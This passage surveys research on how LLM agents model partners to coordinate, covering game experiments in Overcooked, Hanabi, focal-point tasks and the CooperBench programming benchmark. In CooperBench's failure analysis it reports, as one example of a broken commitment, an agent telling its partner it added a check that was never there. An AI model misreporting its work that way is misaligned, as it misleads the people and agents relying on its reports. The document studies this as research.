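Suppose the partner is first-order and both agents have just chosen A. The partner stays at A, as order 1 predicted. Orders 0 and 2 predicted a switch to B, so their weights fall to *e*⁻¹ = 0.37, while order 1 keeps its weight of 1. The adaptive agent's chance of picking order 1 rises from 33% to 1/1.74, or about 58%, and then to 79% if the agents fail to coordinate again. At these odds, the adaptive agent should lose about one round in 15 before it coordinates and score 70, the average Mu and colleagues measured.

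Another version always follows the reasoning order that has made the fewest mistakes so far. It did slightly better than Hedge with most fixed-order partners, but two copies of it scored 0 in the repeated game. Both copies start by assuming a zero-order partner, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other is first-order, and both switch. Because they revise their partner models at the same time, each revision is immediately out of date. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points because their random picks eventually differed. Randomness also helps identical robots at a doorway.

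With a mixture of partners in Overcooked, including programs that don't use an LLM, the adaptive agents needed 48 to 49 steps on average, about the same as the 49 needed by an agent trained by reinforcement learning. But the adaptive agents were more reliable, since their results varied much less.

Agents in larger groups can also all change their choices in the same way at once. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked ten copies of GPT-4.1 to each name a number so that the total would equal a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 60 and all ten say 5, the total of 50 is too low. If all ten then say 7, the total of 70 is too high, and they can keep alternating between too low and too high indefinitely.

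In one condition, Riedl gave the agents different personas and told them to think about what the others might do. The agents settled into more distinct and stable roles, but with 200 groups per condition, their success rate wasn't significantly different. In an earlier test, though, more randomness in the agents' choices raised the odds of success. Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning loops, including some about what the others were thinking.

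### Correct predictions, poor choices

An agent that knows its partner's next move should not need layered reasoning about the partner. Riemer and colleagues tested whether LLMs could use such knowledge in 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured literal theory of mind as the share of the partner's moves that the LLM predicted correctly. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is how many points per round the LLM fell short of the best possible play. They also calculated what the regret would have been if the LLM had played the winning reply to its own predictions.

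| Player | Correct predictions | Regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

A player choosing at random has a regret of 1, so Llama 2 70B played about as well as chance even though it correctly predicted "rock" almost every time. Mixing the three moves evenly is the equilibrium strategy for this game, but it misses easy wins against a predictable opponent.

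The household experiments left open whether correct predictions would have helped. Riemer and colleagues come close to testing this by telling Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do. In rock-paper-scissors, the model's regret fell from 0.44 to 0.24, and to 0.15 when the prompt also stressed getting the highest reward. Being told the partner's move barely helped in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same thing but each has a different favourite. Regret there fell only from 1.39 to 1.34, while the counting program, which had to learn both the payoffs and its partner's habits, had a regret of 0.21.

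By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, played almost perfectly even though its stated predictions of its partner's next move were inaccurate. So poor stated predictions don't prove that an agent will coordinate badly. But DeepSeek-R1's good play depended on the partner. In rock-paper-scissors against a partner that reacted to its moves, its regret rose to 0.91, close to chance.

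Stated predictions can also be less robust than they look. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly above chance on stories found by ExploreToM, a program that searches for cases where it is hard to track who believes what.

### Choosing what stands out

In the two-option game, only what has already happened distinguishes A from B. Real choices usually come with names and associations, and people use these to coordinate. Suppose two strangers each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. They would match 1% of the time by choosing at random, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

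Two robots from different manufacturers that have no convention yet can still coordinate if each chooses the option that stands out, known as a focal point. This works only if the same option stands out to both.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 LLMs with people from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions with a short list of options. Participants either picked any option they liked, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same option as the partner. The score for a question with *K* options is

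$$K \sum_j \frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of participants and *n*ⱼ is how many chose option *j*. The sum is the chance that two participants drawn at random gave the same answer. If 40 out of 50 people choose "Saturday night" from five options and the other 10 choose "Friday lunchtime", the chance is 0.67 and the score is 3.4. Random answers score about 1, and full agreement scores 5. These are the average scores for people and for two families of LLMs:

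| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The LLMs' biggest lead over people comes when nobody is trying to coordinate. People then choose according to their own tastes, which differ, while LLMs from one family tend to give similar answers anyway. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models agreed less, and in Nottingham people clearly beat the pooled models at guessing and coordinating. (The paper also reports that people beat the single families at these two tasks, which doesn't fit the averages above.) Using models from one family is an easy way to get more agreement,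 but it doesn't help with a partner from outside the family, and similar models may share errors.

People did best when the focal point depended on ordinary human experience. When the task was to coordinate on champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people mostly chose money and scored 4.33, while the LLMs often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. From a list of five years, people tended to guess 2000, but many LLMs chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, which few human partners would notice.

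More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote longer justifications and then chose whichever option came first in a shuffled list. Telling each model that it was in Nottingham with a partner from Nottingham worked much better, and raised the pooled LLMs' scores to the human level or above.

LLMs that agree with each other may still disagree with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B on the coordinating task, the score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the local prompt, these gaps shrank to 0.09 and 0.49. If the mix was even, only about half of the possible pairs matched a person with the model, so those pairs must have agreed even less often than these figures suggest.

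They also tested a bargaining game in which two players silently assign each disc on a board to one of them. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Two people earned a combined 51.5 points on average, compared with 60.8 for a person paired with an LLM and 65.6 for a person paired with a program that gave every disc to the nearest player. The program did not model its partner's thinking, but it followed a rule that people also found natural.

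### A partner model without words

When an LLM writes "my partner will fetch a dish", it commits to one guess, even if two others were nearly as likely. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is partly why prompting LLMs to think about a partner helps so little. Its method, ToM2Vec, encodes the partner as ten lists of numbers, which can represent several possibilities at once.

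During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B play together. The partner writes out its reasoning, and the program takes ten snapshots of the partner's internal state along the way. The other agent sees only its own side of the game and learns to produce ten matching lists. If *z*ₖ is a snapshot and *ẑ*ₖ is the agent's prediction of it, training reduces

$$1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k)$$

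which is 0 when every prediction points in the same direction as its target. There is no reward for winning the game, so any improvement in play has to come from learning to predict the partner. In use, the agent produces its ten lists first, then reasons and acts with them in view.

Sivakumaran and colleagues compared several kinds of agent in three Overcooked kitchens. They also asked most of them to choose the partner's next action from six options:

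| Agent | Average score | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 | 55.3% |
| Told to think about its partner | 96.4 | 56.3% |
| Adaptive agent | 98.9 | 60.0% |
| Trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | 61.3% |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 64.0% |
| Given the partner's real intention and next action | 117.7 | Not tested |

These results are some of the best support so far for the original argument. Agents that predicted better generally scored higher, and the agent with exact information scored highest. ToM2Vec achieved about half the gain that exact information did. Each prediction score comes from 300 questions, so a gap of two or three points could be chance, but ToM2Vec's lead over the untrained agent is larger.

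The result for exact information seems to conflict with the rock-paper-scissors tests, in which LLMs made poor use of correct information. One possible reason is that knowing a partner's real plan settles who adapts to whom, as well as improving the forecast. If the partner has already decided to fetch the dish, the other agent can work around that decision.

The adaptive agent gained only 4.2 points over the untrained one, although matching theory-of-mind orders had made a very large difference in tests by Mu and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable because the kitchens and the LLM were different, but the smaller gain fits the finding that matching matters less outside tightly symmetrical tasks.

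ToM2Vec also helped agents work with partners they hadn't trained with. It raised the score by 14 to 21 points, depending on the kitchen, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and by 3 to 15 points with Google's Gemma 4. Both partners were LLMs, not people. The same training also improved play against opponents. In a code-guessing game, it raised an agent's success rate at intercepting another team's secret messages from 87.4% to 93.5%.

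## Hanabi: conventions and shared errors

Unlike agents in Overcooked, which can watch a partner and adapt, players in the card game Hanabi can't see their own cards and have to rely on short hints from their teammates. A hint usually means more than it literally reveals, so a team can know the rules perfectly and still fail because its members interpret hints differently.

### How a hint gets its meaning

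The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a pile in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player points out every card of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or playing a 5. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

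Suppose the game has just started and Alice points out a single green card in Bob's hand. Only a green 1 can be played, and three of the ten green cards are 1s, so without considering the cards he can see, Bob would expect playing it to fail 70% of the time. But Alice can see the card, and she chose to use a hint token on it. Bob can play it safely if they both follow a convention that a colour hint means "play this card". If he assumes that convention but Alice uses colour hints to mean "keep this card", he will probably lose a life.

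According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), people do well at the game even without agreeing on a full set of conventions. Programs that learned by self-play were much worse at this.

### Self-play and Other-Play

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used a self-play method called SAD to train 12 agents that differed in network design and random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners, but pairs of separately trained agents averaged 2.52. In one pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

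Other-Play trains agents to avoid conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, since that scores highest with a training partner. Strangers can't tell those nine apart, so if they choose among them at random, they score 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they score 0.9 every time.

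The colours in Hanabi are as interchangeable as the nine levers. During training, Other-Play shuffles their names separately for each agent, so one agent's red may be the other's blue. It looks for the policies that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where *J* is the team's expected score, π¹ and π² are the two agents' policies, and φ is a random relabelling. A code such as "red means discard your first card" no longer works, because the partner can't tell which colour the other agent calls red. (The designers have to specify which labels are interchangeable. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a later version that learns this, including equivalences that go beyond relabelling.)

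| Training method | With own training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD and both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the card prediction condition, agents also learned to predict whether a card in their own hand was playable, safe to discard or unknown. This made almost no difference with familiar partners, but it raised the average score sevenfold with unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues think the training encouraged all the agents to act on what the hints literally reveal. This result is good evidence that learning to model the game can make coordination more reliable.

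These unfamiliar partners had still trained with the same method, and differences between their networks may have caused much of SAD's collapse. Another self-play agent averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting points.

Playing with people is a harder test. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent trained with both additions and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. But these averages include points from games in which the team lost all its lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Under the usual rules, those games would have scored zero.

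### Off-belief learning

Other-Play doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One of its agents used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called but would baffle a stranger. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, dealt with this by controlling what an agent infers from its partner's past actions:

1. The agent learns to estimate its own hand on the assumption that every past action was random. A random player might give a green hint whatever the number on the card, so the hint reveals the colour and nothing else.
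2. It draws a possible hand from that estimate, imagines taking an action, and simulates what follows if everyone plays well from then on. It learns to choose the actions that lead to the best results.
3. This gives a level 1 agent. To train level 2, the method repeats both steps but assumes that past actions came from a level 1 player. A level 2 agent can therefore infer that its partner probably had a useful reason for a hint. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way.

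The agent values its position at

$$V(o) = \sum_h P_{\text{old}}(h \mid o)\, V_{\text{new}}(h)$$

where *o* is everything the agent has observed and *h* is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The first factor in the sum is how likely *h* would be if everyone had followed the old policy so far (random play, for level 1). The second is the score the agent can expect after *h* if everyone follows the new policy from now on.

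Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices, this method has only one solution. Two developers who use it separately should therefore get compatible agents. The proof applies only when players take turns. At the doorway, both robots choose at once and have no past actions to interpret, so the method could lead to either robot going first, just as self-play could.

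The next table includes a program that imitates human players. (The SAD agents used different network designs, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.)

| Method | With own training partner | With separately trained agents | With the human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
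| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 complicates the argument that better models improve coordination. It wrongly assumes that its partner gives hints at random, and it scores about three points less than the others with a familiar partner. Yet it did far better with the human imitation than agents that had learned their own partners' habits in detail. Ignoring a partner's reasons was safer than making confident guesses based on a different partner. Replacing the random player with a more realistic one improved results at levels 2 to 4, so accuracy did help when every agent built its partner model from the same starting point.

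The results of other kinds of layered reasoning also depend on how the agents train. The Other-Play experiments included agents whose layers each learned a best response to the layer below. When separately trained agents with five layers played together, they averaged only 2.04 points. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained all the layers at the same time and got results competitive with other methods for playing with unfamiliar partners.

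### Playing with human conventions

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built better stand-ins for human players. They trained networks to imitate the play in 101,096 two-player games from an online Hanabi site, then improved them through self-play while penalising departures from human play. Diplodocus was trained in a similar way to play Diplomacy. Players on the Hanabi site follow a published set of conventions called H-Group.

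The table shows how other agents performed with these stand-ins. The last column measures how badly each agent's policy predicts real people's moves in games it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

| Agent | Average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Trained with a human imitation | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
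| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | Not tested |
| Human imitation | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The model trained to imitate human players predicted people's moves best but had the lowest score. It had learned from only 1,858 games and played badly in unfamiliar positions. An agent that trained with such a model as its partner scored 19.41 with moves very unlike people's, so a good partner for people doesn't have to play like them.

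A better imitation still made a better training partner. When Dizdarević and colleagues based the imitation on all the recorded games, the agent that trained with it scored 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the stand-ins scored together. This resembles the Overcooked finding that an exact model of the test partner worked best. It also has the same limitation, since the training and test partners were very similar because the stand-ins began as imitations of the same games.

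DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, did much better when its prompt described the conventions, but it still scored zero in at least half of its two-player games. It played only 100 games, while the other agents played 1,000.

People also use conventions that agents may never learn. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares how often each play failed with how often it should have failed if hints had only their literal meaning. When level 5 off-belief agents played a card immediately after a colour hint, the expected failure rate was 41.1% and the actual rate was 0.8%. The agents had learned, without any human data, that a colour hint marks a card as playable.

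People on the same online site also use a "finesse", in which a hint about one card means that the partner should play a different one. In the clearest cases, these plays failed 5.7% of the time, compared with an expected 69.6%. No level of off-belief learning acquired this convention. Fukushima and Puphal's imitations, trained on human games, also lost the conventions that only people used, so success with an imitated partner may overstate success with a real one. More conventions don't necessarily mean higher scores, though. Level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points with copies of themselves, compared with 18.52 in the human games.

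### Language models with no shared convention

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a much smaller game from the work on off-belief learning. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can turn on a light as a signal without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can guess, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop and gain half a point.

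If Bob guesses, and has probability *q* of reading the light as Alice intends, the pair's expected score is 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 points. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so using the light is better only when *q* is above 0.75, and two strangers have no reason to be that confident.

Many frontier models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned it on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned in one game that a light naturally meant a dog. Mixed pairs averaged well below 5 points. The much smaller Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B almost always removed the wall. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 but made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini worse. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

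Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy also made them worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. Giving both agents the same written principles for coordinating did help. They then consistently chose the safe option and scored 5. Hayler and colleagues present such simple games as a minimum test, since success in them wouldn't guarantee success in real settings.

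### When a belief is worth acting on

The 75% threshold depends on the prizes and penalties in that game. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, derive a similar threshold for any team whose members act on what they infer about each other. Their paper is a preprint. Of the 73 predictions they recorded before testing, 21 failed, 48 held, 3 held in part and 1 was not scored.

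They measure performance on a scale where 0 is a team that plays safe without using beliefs about its members, and 1 is the same team acting on correct beliefs. Suppose a proportion *a* of the beliefs are correct, and acting on a wrong one is worth *l*. If the effects simply add up, the team's benefit is

$$B = a + (1-a)\,l$$

The break-even accuracy is the point where *B* = 0. Rearranging gives *a*(1 − *l*) = −*l*, so

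$$a^* = \frac{-l}{1-l}$$

If a wrong belief does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, *l* = −2 and the break-even accuracy is 2/3. Out of three beliefs, the two correct ones gain 2 in total and the wrong one loses 2. If *l* = −9, the break-even accuracy is 90%. If acting on a wrong belief is no worse than playing safe, there is no threshold. Falling below the threshold may be one reason household agents often did worse when they had to predict their partners, since many of their predictions were wrong.

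In a test with four-player Hanabi, Beaumaster and Schrater gave each player one of two hidden "dialects". In one, a colour hint means "play the newest of these cards" and a number hint means "keep these cards". In the other, the meanings are swapped. Players have to give hints in the receiver's dialect, so the team depends on 12 beliefs, one for each player about each teammate's dialect. A team that gave only hints that were safe in both dialects scored 11 to 13 points, and a team that knew every dialect scored 18 to 20.

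They then deliberately made some of the beliefs wrong. The break-even accuracy rose from 0.62 when the team had five lives to 0.845 when it had one. A partner model with an accuracy of 0.75 would therefore help a team with five lives but harm a team with one.

People face the same problem. When Diplomacy players judged whether messages were lies, they were correct 91.4% of the time, but they would have been correct 94.9% of the time if they had trusted every message. Acting on suspicion was therefore better only if believing a lie did more than six times as much harm as making a false accusation.

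### Errors that happen together

Two teams with equally accurate beliefs can perform very differently, depending on whether their members are wrong at the same time. Suppose a team relies on two beliefs, each correct 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, both beliefs are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and at least one is wrong with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the beliefs are always right or wrong together, both probabilities are 0.2.

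| The task fails if | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both beliefs are wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |

For partly shared errors with correlation *r*, the failure rate is 0.04 + 0.16*r* when teammates can cover for each other and 0.36 − 0.16*r* when everyone has to be right, so shared errors are harmful in the first case and helpful in the second. Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version of this for larger numbers of beliefs. They also prove that if wrong beliefs affect each other's consequences and can do harm, no rule based on accuracy alone can correctly decide, for every possible partner model, when it is worth using.

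In Hanabi, teammates can often cover for each other. If Bob holds a card that the team must not lose, any of the other three players can save it with a hint, unless all three have misread his dialect. In games with two or more lives, making the three share their errors lowered the team's benefit by 0.17 to 0.35 at the same accuracy. With five lives and 70% accuracy, a team with independent errors had a benefit of 0.26, while a team with shared errors had a benefit of −0.09, which is worse than playing safe.

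With only one life, a single misreading can also end the game. Beaumaster and Schrater predicted that shared errors would then help overall because they affect fewer players. Instead, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so this was one of their failed predictions.

### Three copies of one model

To see whether real models share errors, they gave five LLMs a record of the first two rounds of 250 games, described both dialects and asked which dialect each player used. They drew four separate answers from each model and used them as the beliefs of different players. The results below cover only players who had received a hint, since there was no evidence about the others. The last two rows show teams in which each observer is a different model.

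| Observers | Accuracy of one | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Mixed Claude models | 82.6% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Mixed Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini | 79.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

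Better models made joint failures less common, but by far less than their individual accuracy would suggest. From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, a single observer's error rate fell from 32% to 11%, while the chance that all three observers were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%.

For example, suppose a model always misreads 9 players in every 100 and guesses at random between two options for another 40. Its error rate is 9% + 20% = 29%, and three copies are all wrong about 9% + 40%/8 = 14% of players. If a better model reads those 40 correctly but still misreads the other 9, its error rate falls to 9%, and three copies are all wrong 9% of the time. The better model removes only the errors that copies could catch for each other, so all three copies share every error that remains.

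The real results fit this pattern. When one answer from GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, the other three answers did too in 41% of cases. For Opus 5.5, the figure was 78%. Beaumaster and Schrater express the loss as an effective number of observers,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln P(\text{all wrong})}{\ln P(\text{one wrong})}$$

which is 3 for three independent observers and 1 for three that always fail together. It was 1.64 for GPT-5.4-mini and only 1.11 for Opus 5.5. Setting Opus 5.5 to its maximum reasoning effort used 13 times as many tokens per answer but improved neither its accuracy about hinted players nor its effective number of observers.

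Most of the shared errors came from players who were hard for any model to read. The rest were specific to each model, and this part was larger for more accurate models. Mixing models can remove only the model-specific errors, which may be why it helped only modestly. The four Claude models were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5, but a mixed team jointly misread 7.5% of hinted players instead of 9.0%. With roughly 750 hinted players, a gap that small could partly be chance.

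Copies of one model may share a convention more easily, but a team that has already agreed on a convention can keep it while using different models to interpret events.

Sharing information, like sharing a model, can lead to shared errors. In a forecasting tournament, people who could see their teammates' forecasts were wrong together more often than people on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training were not wrong together more often. People may have chosen their teams, so this doesn't prove that seeing the forecasts caused the shared errors.

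In the Hanabi test, a program gave hints based on the LLMs' answers, so the LLMs didn't play the game themselves. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of their beliefs, but the models had no chance to discuss or correct those beliefs.

### Inaccurate models that helped

A partner model can be useful even when its accuracy is low. In another task, a coordinator assigned jobs to 12 workers, each of whom followed one of ten hidden rules. Left alone, the workers chose suitable jobs but not the best ones. Giving a worker the wrong type of job wasted a round or, at higher penalties, removed the worker for several rounds.

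If errors were randomly distributed, a program would have to identify the rules correctly 65.5% to 77.9% of the time, depending on the penalty, for acting on its beliefs to do as well as leaving the workers alone. Seven trained programs were correct only 42% to 53% of the time, so a test based on accuracy would have rejected all of them. Yet acting on their beliefs beat leaving the workers alone in 33 of 35 combinations of program and penalty. Fewer than 0.4% of the errors that Beaumaster and Schrater examined led to the wrong type of job, so the programs were accurate about the distinction that mattered most.

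Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 49.6% accuracy, also improved the results at all three penalty levels tested. Haiku 4.5, with 33% accuracy, improved them when mistakes only wasted a round but had no clear benefit at the higher penalties.

### Testing the team before using the model

Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test called the Blind-Spot Gate, which estimates a team's benefit without letting the model control the team. A simulator first runs the team with correct beliefs, then with one belief wrong, then with two. Separate tests measure how often the model makes each error and each pair of errors. The estimate is

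$$\hat B = b_0 + \sum_u q_u c_u + \sum_{u<v} P_{uv} I_{uv}$$

where *b*₀ is the benefit with correct beliefs, *q*ᵤ is how often belief *u* is wrong, and *c*ᵤ is the effect of that error alone. *P*ᵤᵥ is how often beliefs *u* and *v* are wrong together, and *I*ᵤᵥ is the extra effect when they are. The team uses the model only if the estimate is above zero.

Suppose two beliefs are each wrong 40% of the time. Having both correct is worth 1, each error subtracts 1, and making both errors subtracts another 1. If the errors are independent, the expected value is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.04, so the model is barely worth using. If the errors are fully shared, it is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the team should play safe.

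On 57 combinations of language-model team and setting, a rule based on accuracy approved an average of 3.2 clearly harmful ones per trial, while the gate approved none. The gate did reject about two clearly beneficial ones per trial, compared with five for the accuracy rule. Beaumaster and Schrater developed the gate on these same combinations, so their later test on a program that infers dialects statistically is more convincing. There, the accuracy rule approved something clearly harmful in 17 of 20 trials and the gate did so in one. (They had predicted none, so this counts among the failures.)

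The gate needs a simulator that can run the team with chosen errors, which will be hard to build for many real tasks. The gate also leaves out the extra effects of three or more errors at once. When people can safely watch the team play, direct measurement becomes more accurate than the gate after about 80 games.

A simpler precaution that also worked well in Hanabi was to use the statistical program's beliefs only for players it had enough evidence about, and to give everyone else hints that were safe in either dialect. In all 30 settings tested, this beat giving everyone safe hints. After one observed round, its benefit was 0.30, while acting on every belief scored between −0.18 and −0.74.

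## Software projects and pooled evidence

In Hanabi, researchers could measure what agents believed about each other. Studies of larger LLM teams rarely do this. They usually give the same job to teams built on different models and compare the results, which shows whether more capable models make better teams. This comparison is useful in practice, but it tests the argument about world models only indirectly, because a model's capability is a proxy for the fidelity of its world model.

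Software is a good place to start because automated tests can check whether the agents' work fits together.

### Two features, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents add different new features to the same real open-source project. For example, one agent might change how a program saves images while the other adds a backup step to the same code.

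1. Each agent gets its own copy of the project and a description of its own feature, but not its partner's.
2. The agents work at the same time and can take up to 100 actions each. They can message each other whenever they like, but they can't see each other's code.
3. A program merges the two sets of changes. If both agents have rewritten the same lines in incompatible ways, they both fail. (A small model first fixes conflicts that are only about formatting.)
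4. Automated tests for both features then run on the merged program. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

The two features in each task are compatible, since Khatua and colleagues wrote a combined solution that passes all the tests. But in 77% of tasks, their separate solutions for the two features conflict. Two good programmers who ignored each other's work would therefore often fail.

When two agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each added one feature, they succeeded in about 25% of tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. The single agent knows both plans, so it doesn't have to predict what a partner will do. Working in pairs reduced success rates less for two weaker Qwen models, but those models also succeeded less often alone, so their rates had less room to fall.

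A smaller test used teams of two, three and four agents. The success rate fell from 68.6% to 46.5% to 30.0%. Part of this drop may have a simple explanation. If each new agent brings another feature that has to work, a larger team has more ways to fail even if the agents never get in each other's way. The table compares the measured rates with two simple models, both set to match the result for two agents:

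| Agents | Measured success | If each agent's part works or fails independently | If each pair of agents fits or clashes independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 56.8% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 47.1% | 10.4% |

The measured rates are lower than extra features alone would predict, but they fall more slowly than the number of pairs grows. The test covered only 46 tasks from three sets. Pairs succeeded far more often on these tasks than on the full benchmark, so the tasks were unusually easy. None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 46, so the teams may not all have attempted the same tasks.

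### Messages that prevented collisions

Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without messages, and the success rate was not significantly different. When the agents could send messages, they spent up to a fifth of their actions on them.

The messages did do something useful. They significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of merges had conflicts, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. (These are correlations, and an agent that plans early may be better organised in other ways.)

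But a clean merge only shows that the agents edited different places. In one failed task, two agents carefully divided up the lines of a file but never discussed what values their code should use. Each knew where its partner was working but had a poor idea of what that partner was building. This is a failure at the second step of the argument, because the agents' accurate information didn't cover what they needed to coordinate on.

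### Wrong beliefs and broken promises

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectation | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan but writes code as if the partner's changes won't exist |
| Broken commitment | 32% | An agent promises to add a check, reports that it has done so, and the check is missing |
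| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

Only the wrong expectations are clearly failures to model a partner, and even some of these may be failures to act on a correct model. An agent might be able to repeat its partner's plan accurately and still ignore it when writing code. Khatua and colleagues read the agents' messages and code but didn't ask the agents what they expected their partners to do, so we can't tell the two kinds of failure apart from the records.

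Broken commitments also leave one agent with a false belief, though a reasonable one. An agent with a better model of its partner might have been more suspicious and asked to see the code, but the more direct solution is for the partner to do what it promised. With only 50 records, the difference between 42% and 32% is five cases, which is too few to conclude that wrong expectations are the bigger problem.

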